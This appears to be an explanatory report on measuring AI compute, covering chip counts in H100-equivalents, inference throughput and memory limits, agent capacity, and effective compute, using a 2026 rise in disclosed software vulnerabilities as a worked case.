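# Measuring effective AI compute: throughput, dual use and diffusion across users

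## What is being measured: chips, runs and results

In artificial intelligence, compute means the arithmetic that computer chips perform to build and run AI models. It is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can count, because companies make chips, ship them and report them to shareholders. Many forecasts therefore start from a number of chips and end with a claim about what AI will be able to do. Between the two, chips work or stand idle, they work for one customer or another, the models on them succeed or fail, and someone has to notice and record the successes. A change at any of these steps changes the number of successes recorded.

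In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in software on its own. Software makers and outside researchers may publish such flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually with a severity score. In June, disclosures of serious flaws at 21 large organizations reached about 1,550, a little over three times the earlier monthly record of about 490, according to Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI. Its first count had put the multiple above 3.5, before corrections to the older records. The July total was around 2,500. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that flaws had become easier to find, and adds that more people may also have been looking. Estimating how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more people running them requires separating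 several quantities that are often grouped together as "AI compute".

### Operations, training and inference

An operation, or FLOP (for floating-point operation), is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Operations per second, or FLOP/s, is the rate at which a chip performs these steps. The total number of operations equals this rate multiplied by time. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* uses the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In one hour it can perform at most 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations, though real work almost never keeps a chip at its rated speed.

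AI developers use these operations mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts example text well. Inference uses the finished model to do work. A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually parts of words. Each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token at inference. Training takes about 6N per token because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate the adjustments.

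The same guide applies the rule to a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is about ten days for a cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 27 years for one H100 at its full rating. Running the model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so inference overtakes training in total operations once users have put 6 trillion tokens through the model, three times the amount in its training text. The rule is approximate because very long texts take more operations than it predicts, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

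### Counting chips

The stock of chips is everything makers have delivered so far, and the addition is what they deliver in one quarter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the stock at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, counting the five largest designers. It also reports that the capacity *added* each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly 6 times in 2023. If quarterly sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise every quarter. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest twelve months of deliveries will always make up about 60% of the stock and the latest two years about 84%, so the total depends little on how soon owners scrap their old chips.

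A bare count of chips misleads, however, because newer chips do more. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and buys much of its supply through the chip company Broadcom. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The H100-equivalent deals with this by weighting each chip by its rated speed:

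H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, measures chips in H100-equivalents. A TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rating, so one million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database uses the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and compares chips on 8-bit numbers because developers now use these widely for both training and inference. The number format needs stating because halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. The format seldom changes the comparison between chips, because most of them speed up in the same proportion.

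The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That stock consisted of about 20 million chips, which suggests the average chip was slower than an H100. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The estimates are precise enough to track growth of 2.5 times a year, but not to show whether one company has 20% more computing capacity than another. A chip's rated speed is also only a rough guide to the work it delivers.

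### Agents, attempts and capability

Throughput is the work done per unit of time. For language models it is usually measured in tokens per second, and it depends heavily on what users ask for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the total throughput of Nvidia's newest generation of chips, counting those installed or delivered by the end of 2025, if they ran a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million, one-fortieth as many, for requests with 128,000.

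An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count each continuously running session as one agent. They project how many chips the supply of fast memory allows from 2025 through 2027, multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once, and arrive at tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. To convert those hours into revenue, Li and Bye assume that 20% of compute serves paying customers. Their calculation doesn't measure whether the agents finish their tasks, and they note that the quality of the work varies.

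An attempt is one run of a model or agent at one task. For example, an agent might receive the source code of a web browser and a limit of two million tokens, and either find a flaw or not. Capability is how hard a task the system can do, at a given time, in one attempt within a stated budget such as this token limit. Ten thousand copies of a model make ten thousand times as many attempts as one copy, but each attempt is still equally likely to succeed.

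### An accounting identity

These quantities fit into one line:

Results counted in a period = chip capacity × share in use × share given to the task × attempts per unit of compute × chance of success per attempt × share of successes that are new and confirmed

The equation holds by definition and makes no prediction. Each factor after the first is a ratio whose denominator cancels against what comes before it (compute used over compute available, compute for the task over compute used, and so on), so the product has to equal the final count. The factors are also not independent. For example, longer attempts succeed more often, but fewer of them fit on a chip.

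*Chip capacity* is the amount of computing the chips could do in a given period, measured for instance in H100-equivalents multiplied by hours. Outsiders can estimate it from company accounts and analysts' reports, as Epoch AI does.

*Share in use* is the fraction of that capacity that is running. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, but some then wait months for a building or a power supply, and others are installed but idle. Data centre operators have the records, but most others can only guess.

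*Share given to the task* is even harder for an outsider to measure. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates, which Epoch AI began to publish in September 2026, of how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. Flaw-hunting is a much narrower category than any of these. A company that sells access to its model could work out the share from its customers' requests, but nobody has a comparable record of requests for models that people download and run on their own machines.

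*Attempts per unit of compute* depends on the chips, the software that runs the model, and how many tokens an attempt takes. Independent testers can measure much of it. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system to measure how many agents the system can run at once, per megawatt, at an acceptable speed. This factor changes quickly. Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew 2.6-fold, which implies about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of rated compute.

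*Chance of success per attempt* is the term that depends most on capability. Anyone with access to a model and a set of tasks with checkable answers can measure it. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many such tests into one scale, and for each test a fitted curve converts a model's position on the scale back into an expected score. But an index of general capability does not directly give the odds of finding a flaw in a particular browser. The chance in the identity is also an average over everyone who runs the model, including novices, and over the tasks they choose. If better models lead people to attempt harder problems, the average can stay flat while capability rises.

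The *share of successes that are new and confirmed* depends on who checks them. A hundred agents may find the same flaw, but it counts only once. For software, the checkers are mostly the products' makers and the organizations authorized to issue CVE records, and their practices differ. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Linux project gained this authority in February 2024 and began issuing records for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for two years. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that security forecasters attribute the 2026 rise to both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Timing also makes the share harder to measure, because the catalogue counts flaws by publication date. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic put the number of serious flaws found with Mythos Preview at more than ten thousand, while all reporting organizations together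 published about 5,800 in all of April and May. The share can even exceed one in a month when checkers clear a backlog.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a company has about 1,400 H100-equivalents, which provide a million H100-equivalent-hours a month, and some of its customers use its model to look for software flaws. Every number in the table is invented.

| | Starting month | More running | Better model |
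|---|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity (H100-equivalent-hours) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share in use | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share given to flaw-hunting | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Attempts per H100-equivalent-hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Attempts made* | *10,000* | *100,000* | *10,000* |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| *Successes* | *100* | *1,000* | *1,000* |
| Share new and confirmed | 50% | 50% | 5% |
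| Results counted | 50 | 500 | 50 |

In the "more running" column, the model is unchanged. The company has doubled its chips, and interest among security researchers has risen fivefold as they heard about the model, so published flaws rise tenfold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, which gives a fair way to divide the credit. The extra chips' share is log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 30%, and the extra interest gets the other 70%.

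In the "better model" column, each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, but the published count does not change, because many of the thousand successes are duplicates and the people who check reports have time to confirm only fifty a month. Someone who followed only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that AI had improved sharply in one case and stalled in the other.

In the real figures, the count of serious flaws at the 21 organizations rose by about 60% between June and July 2026. Rated compute that grows 2.6-fold in a year grows by about 8% a month. New chips can therefore explain only a small part of that jump, and the rest must come from the other five factors, for which the public figures are much poorer.

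## From a chip's rated speed to the work it delivers

A chip's rated speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In practice they often wait, mostly for data. A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in memory beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can multiply by them. The chip's memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can fetch data from that memory, measured in bytes per second.

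Each step of a model's work therefore needs some time for calculation and some time for moving data. The two can overlap, because a chip can load the weights for one layer of the model while it calculates the layer before. The step then takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

time per step = max(calculation time, data-moving time)

A higher rated speed shortens only the calculation. If moving the data takes longer, a chip with twice the rated speed finishes no sooner.

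Two Nvidia chips come close to a controlled test of this. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm, puts the H200's throughput at up to 1.9 times the H100's on Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. An H200 still counts as one H100 when compute is measured in H100-equivalents.

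### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Epoch AI based its estimate of the world's token supply on this rule, starting from a single rack of 72 GB200 chips. These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, and fast links between them let them share one copy of a model. The model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

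The rack is rated to perform 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and to move 576 × 10¹² bytes per second out of memory. It can therefore do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Work that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

Reading the prompt is called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the rack processes its 8,000 tokens in parallel and uses each weight it fetches for many of them. Applying the weights takes 2 × 32 × 10⁹ operations per token, or about 0.7 milliseconds for all 8,000 tokens. Attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user, or about B milliseconds for B users.

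Moving the data takes much less time. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.9 milliseconds, however many users share the pass. The rack also stores intermediate results that attention will need later, in the KV cache (for "keys and values"). The cache takes up about 280 megabytes per user, and writing it adds only 0.0005 milliseconds per user. With 100 users, prefill needs 100 milliseconds of calculation and less than 1 millisecond of data movement.

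Writing the answer, or decoding, is instead limited by data movement. Each new token depends on the one before, so the rack has to go through the model once for every token. For a 1,000-token answer, it reads the 500 gigabytes 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. It also reads each user's KV cache at every step, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. Each pass needs little calculation because it handles only one token per user. With 100 users, decoding needs 918 milliseconds of data movement and about 50 of calculation, so the arithmetic units are idle about 95% of the time.

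| Time in milliseconds for B users | Calculation | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens) | 1.0B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decoding (1,000 tokens) | 0.5B | 868 + 0.5B |
| Both | 1.5B | 869 + 0.5B |

Epoch AI's derivation gives the calculation time for decoding as 0.3B in one place and 0.5B in another. The table uses 0.5B because that is the value in Epoch AI's final formula.

### Keeping the arithmetic units busy

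Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Batching, which means serving many users in the same pass, divides that time among them. It comes to 8.7 milliseconds each with 100 users and 1 millisecond each with 869.

Chunked prefill makes use of the idle time. While the rack decodes answers for one batch of users, its arithmetic units have time to spare, so the software gives them pieces of the next batch's prompts. Calculation and data movement for both stages then run side by side, and a full cycle takes

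cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The two terms are equal at B = 869. With fewer users, memory limits the rack's speed, and each additional user raises its total output per second. At 869 users, the rack produces 869,000 tokens in 1.30 seconds, or about 667,000 tokens per second. The same work would take 2.17 seconds if prefill and decoding ran one after the other. Above 869 users, calculation limits the speed. Each additional user then adds 1,000 tokens and 1.5 milliseconds, so throughput stays at about 667,000 tokens per second while everyone waits longer.

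The crossover depends on the inputs. With 0.3B for decoding, it would be near 1,090 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI finds that it drops to 130, because attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The overlap is also imperfect in practice, since each user's attention uses that user's own cache and does not combine neatly with other work, which Epoch AI allows for in its detailed figures.

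Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Every correct guess saves a pass, along with the 500 gigabytes that pass would have read. At a fixed number of users, this roughly triples decoding speed, according to Epoch AI, and multiplies overall throughput by 1.6 to 2, since it does not speed up prefill. It helps only while memory is the limit. Checking the guesses takes extra calculation, so the rack also reaches its ceiling with fewer users.

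### From theory to measured racks

With these refinements, Epoch AI puts the rack's theoretical throughput at 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another. It then corrected its theoretical calculation using measurements from InferenceX, a benchmark that *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as running continuously on hundreds of chips. Using 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Each token takes a further 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to one another.

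At 65% efficiency, the calculation term rises from 1.5B to 2.3B milliseconds, which alone would cap the rack at about 433,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI calibrates the 640,000 down to 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip. For each output token, the rack also processes eight prompt tokens, so it runs nine tokens through the weights. The total is 400,000 × 9 × 6.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 32% of the rack's rating, not counting attention.

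The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's uncorrected theory overestimated the results of the measured runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but the largest runs of this model used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Even in training, where chips process long stretches of text in parallel and calculation is usually the limit, they commonly run at only about a third of their rated speed. Developers measure this as model FLOP utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives a typical range of 35–50% for well-tuned work and 10–20% for poorly tuned work. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. At 40%, one H100 would take about 67 years to train the example model, compared with 27 years at its full rated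 speed.

Utilization in this sense differs from the "share in use" in the accounting identity. A chip can run continuously and still spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. An operator would log that chip as fully in use, and the loss would appear in the identity as fewer attempts per unit of compute.

Epoch AI estimated total throughput by multiplying the throughput of one rack by the number of racks. About 27,000 GB200 racks at 400,000 tokens per second each give 10.8 billion tokens per second. Another 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, which has more memory and a higher rating, bring the total to around 20 billion.

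| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

A prompt sixteen times as long cuts output by much more than a factor of sixteen, again because of attention. These racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI chips by rated speed, so the totals leave out more than half the hardware. The totals also hold only if every chip counted serves this one model and none is used for training or research.

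### Total throughput and speed per user

Epoch AI's estimate also requires that each user receive at least 35 tokens per second, close to what several commercial services delivered when Epoch checked. Changing this minimum changes the total. The table below applies the three measured corrections to the cycle-time formula and leaves out speculative decoding.

| Users at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
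|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,000 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 105,000 | 105 |
| 4,500 | 292,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 356,000 | 36 |

Going from 100 users to 10,000 multiplies the rack's output by 29 and makes each user's answer about 3.5 times slower. Memory bandwidth remains the limit up to about 4,500 users instead of 869, because real chips fall further short of their rated bandwidth than of their rated calculation speed.

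Measurements show the same trade. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmark organization MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's next generation of rack. With 1,536 requests at once the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests it produced 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 per user, and nine in ten saw a first token within 0.2 seconds. The larger total is 61 times the smaller, on the same kind of hardware. (Totals also depend on the model and the prompts, so these figures can't be set beside Epoch AI's 400,000.)

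Even the ranking of chips can change with the speed users expect. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, at a fixed 75 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's B200 produced 255 tokens per second per chip, the newer B300 produced 247, and AMD's MI355X produced 91. At 100 tokens per second per user, the B300 came out ahead of the B200. The runs used different serving programs, so some of the differences come from software.

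One way to deal with this is to set a required speed and then count how much work meets it. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring "goodput", the number of requests per second that finish within every stated time limit. As load increases, throughput can keep rising while goodput falls, because the system accepts more requests than it can answer in time. The agent benchmark from Artificial Analysis applies the same principle, with limits on both the speed and the wait for the first token. Such a count is more useful than peak throughput for forecasting how many attempts a fleet of chips can make. However, an agent searching for software flaws overnight may not need to be fast, and operators can run such work at the slow, high-volume end of the range.

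### What agents change

The calculation above treats each request as new, but an agent calls the model many times in a session, and each time the software resends the whole history with a little added. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built a benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the runs with DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

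Most of that input is text the model has already processed. If its KV cache is still stored, the system can skip the prefill for it. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.5 billion tokens per second for long prompts assumes no such reuse and may therefore be too low for agents. But the caches take up memory, so reuse is limited by memory capacity as well as speed. Quilici and colleagues compared eight-chip servers with B200s and B300s. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its server could hold caches for about twice as many tokens (43 million, compared with 22 million for the B200 server) because the model's weights take up the same amount of memory on both. With 384 simultaneous sessions, the B300 server had 91% of the input it needed in fast memory. The B200 server, with only 196 sessions, had 73% and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

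How much this memory helps depends on the software. In one of the tests on GB200 chips, the program divided the cache into four parts. Sessions often returned to the wrong part, so the chips had to reprocess the whole history. The system reused 28.8% of the cached text when it could have reused 96%, and throughput fell to 0.6 times that of a simpler arrangement.

The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran one eight-chip B300 server under a load of 512 coding sessions for eight hours, with and without a shared store of flash memory for old caches. Nexithon Technologies reports that the store raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated work done earlier in the same session. Better code can also produce similar gains without new equipment. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that after the company's AI system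 rewrote the code that ran a smaller DeepSeek model, peak throughput was three times that of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200 chips.

WEKA and doubleAI were testing products they sell, and operators that already tune their systems well would gain less. Still, a threefold gain is larger than a year's growth in the world's rated compute, and none of it shows up in a count of chips. (These programs run an unchanged model faster. Improvements to the models themselves are a separate source of gains.)

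### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for some of what a rated speed leaves out. The index models how much a chip can deliver on a fixed workload, given its calculation speed, memory and links to other chips, relative to a GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work. Its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of an H100.

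A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows how memory can produce a gap of that size. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model takes 500, which leaves 140 for users' caches. At 128,000 tokens, each cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server can hold about 31 users, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes. After one copy of the model, it has room for about 4,500 users, or 63 per chip, which is 16 times as many. The rack also splits the weights across more chips, so each GB300 reads only 7 gigabytes of them for every pass through the model, compared with 62.5 for each H100.

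A chip's capacity depends on how many others it is grouped with. The index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the two use the same silicon. But on the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers delivered more per dollar than full racks, partly because the program that directs requests around a rack could become the bottleneck.

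Measured results agree with the index in direction but vary widely in size. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own Artificial Analysis benchmark results of 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. That is 41 times as many per chip, but about 24 times as many per megawatt, because the newer chip uses more power. A summary of InferenceX results on the forum SemiWiki reports that Blackwell produces between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on how fast the answers must come. The factor of 25 is reasonable for one kind of work at one range of speeds, but it would be considerably higher or lower for others.

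### How fast capacity grows

Total capacity rises when companies install more chips and when the average chip gets better at the work. The doubling of newly added capacity every nine months reflects the increase in chips, but includes improvements in the chips only where they appear in rated speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

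| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Rated compute added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total rated compute (8-bit), latest year | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Total rated compute, Epoch AI's May 2026 trend | 3.4× | 7 months |
| Total memory bandwidth, Epoch AI's May 2026 trend | 4.1× | 6 months |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5 to 6 months |

Li calculated the figures of 2.6 and 4.6 in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by applying the index to Epoch AI's record of chip sales. The older trend of 3.4 probably still includes some of the 2023 surge, when additions grew sixfold. In May, Epoch AI used 3.4 to project token supply, reasoning that whichever of calculation and memory grows more slowly must eventually limit the total. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year.

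Capacity for agents has grown faster than rated compute because the index gives new chips much more weight than old ones. Suppose a fleet consists of 100 H100s and 10 GB300s. By rated speed it is worth 100 + 10 × 2.5 = 125 H100s, and by the index 100 + 10 × 25 = 350. If its owner buys 40 more GB300s, rated speed grows 1.8-fold to 225 and the index grows 3.9-fold to 1,350. If the owner then buys another 50, rated speed grows 1.6-fold and the index 1.9-fold, so the two growth rates are much closer.

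The gap therefore depends on new chips replacing old ones. Both growth rates should be extended into the future only if the next generation of chips improves on Blackwell's memory and links as much as Blackwell improved on the H100's. Over two years, those rates would multiply agent capacity by 21 and rated compute by 6.8. The index also models hardware on a fixed workload, so a real operator's growth could be higher or lower as its software and its customers' requests change.

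### One unit or many

Shafiq and Biewer think no single unit will remain adequate, because chip designs are diverging. They propose modelling each architecture separately, recording what currently limits it in design, manufacturing and deployment, and estimating what would happen if that limit went away. Their best example is Groq's LPU, which keeps its memory on the processor itself. Epoch AI's figure for total memory bandwidth counts only the separate memory chips that most AI processors use, so it leaves out LPUs, even though an LPU moves data at 150 trillion bytes per second, roughly 15 times as fast as a B200. But on-chip memory is expensive and takes up a lot of space, so a large model has to be spread over a great many LPUs. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology, which suggests such designs will matter commercially.

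Even what counts as an "operation" can differ between chip designs. FuriosaAI's chips use a more complex basic operation than the matrix multiplication in Nvidia's chips, and Shafiq and Biewer argue that this operation does more computation per unit of data. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that AI agents' workloads differ widely in how much calculation they need relative to memory speed and memory size, so different chips suit different jobs.

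Rules that rely on simple units can miss these differences. American export controls use a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The multiplication adjusts for number format, so an H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit mode. But an H200 gets the same score despite its higher throughput. The controls also limit the bandwidth of a chip's separate memory, which accounts for improvements like the H200's, but an LPU would score zero and pass because it has no separate memory.

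The case for a single unit is that outsiders can estimate how many chips of each type a company has sold, but seldom know what the buyers run on them. Rated speed is enough to add up the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Using the same sales database, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that together these chips require more than 10 gigawatts of power. Separate models for each architecture would give a total only if someone chose a common workload, and the total would then depend on that choice.

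A chip's rated speed also stays the same, while measurements of its performance go out of date quickly. Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's MI355X running SGLang, another open-source serving program, matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August 2026. An update to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. An index that followed every such change would be hard to compare from year to year, but one that ignored them would have some of the weaknesses of rated speed.

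For now, unusual designs are also a small part of the total. Shafiq and Biewer expect chips like Nvidia's to dominate until 2028, and concede that extending a single trend to that date may not cause large errors. Google's and Amazon's chips differ from Nvidia's in many details, but their results are not wildly different. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that Google's TPUv7 gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in one like-for-like test. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat the GB300 on cost per token in some comparisons. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips each company has.

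Even when compute is measured in a single unit, the choice of chip rating can change a conclusion. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the advantage the United States would have over China in AI compute produced in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled. The advantage was 21-fold using the 8-bit rating of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 49-fold using the 4-bit rating.

H100-equivalents are still a sound way to count the world's chips and estimate how large a training run those chips could support, but a poor measure of how many agents they could run. Estimating the number of agents requires a conversion rate for a specific model, prompt length and speed per agent. By Li's figures for agent work, a million GB300s are equivalent to 25 million H100s, ten times as many as their rated speed implies.

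## Effective compute: counting better software as extra hardware

Forecasters convert better software into hardware in much the same way as they convert new chips into H100s. If a new training method reaches a given result with a quarter of the operations, a company that adopts it is roughly as well off as one that keeps the old method and buys four times the chips. Effective compute is the amount the old method would have needed:

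effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* starts from a curve of capability against training compute. A software improvement shifts the curve to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the multiplier. Its usual name is the compute-equivalent gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, take the term from 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues and write it as a ratio:

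compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for equal performance

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and improved methods. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, which relates performance to compute, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from extra operations and a factor of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, from better methods.

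The company never trained a 2025-style model with 10²⁶ operations, so that figure comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

Some real comparisons need less guesswork. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Sanderson and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with earlier translation systems. A small transformer translated English to French at least as well as the best earlier system, with 23 times less training compute (3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹). A larger transformer matched another system using about one-fiftieth of the compute.

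Comparisons between whole modern models are rougher. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million for similar or slightly worse results. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at about 11-fold, but this ratio also reflects differences in the chips and training text the two companies used.

### Three quantities with one name

People use "effective compute" for at least three things. In Davidson's example it is the compute that went into training, adjusted for better methods.

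Others use the term to mean the compute available for serving users at a fixed quality. Suppose a smaller model in 2026 answers as well as the company's best 2025 model, using a third of the operations per answer. The same chips can then supply three times as many answers of that quality. In the accounting identity, this gain raises the number of attempts per unit of compute, while a better-trained model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds.

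"Effective compute" also serves as a general index of progress. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that each tenfold increase moves a model up by about one standard deviation of human ability. The estimate is based partly on exam results, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Such an index includes everything that made the later model better, including extra operations.

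Multiplying these quantities counts the same gain twice. A forecaster might infer from test scores that the 2026 model is worth ten times the compute of the 2025 one, and then multiply by 3.3 for better methods. The result, 33, is too high because the tenfold increase already includes the gain from better methods.

Combining training gains with serving gains causes a less obvious error. A company can use better methods to build a stronger model that takes as much compute to run as the old one, or a model that matches the old one but takes less compute to run. Multiplying the training gain of 3.3 by the serving gain of 3 gives a tenfold increase, but no chip achieves this, because each chip-hour runs either the stronger model or the more efficient one. If the company splits its chips equally, half of them supply 1.5 times the old number of answers at the old quality, and the other half supply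 half the old number at the higher quality.

Even when improvements to training are separate, their combined gain seldom equals the product of their individual gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared the complete model with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured advantage over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 because some of the improvements overlap.

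### The multiplier depends on the test

The most common test of "equal performance" is loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

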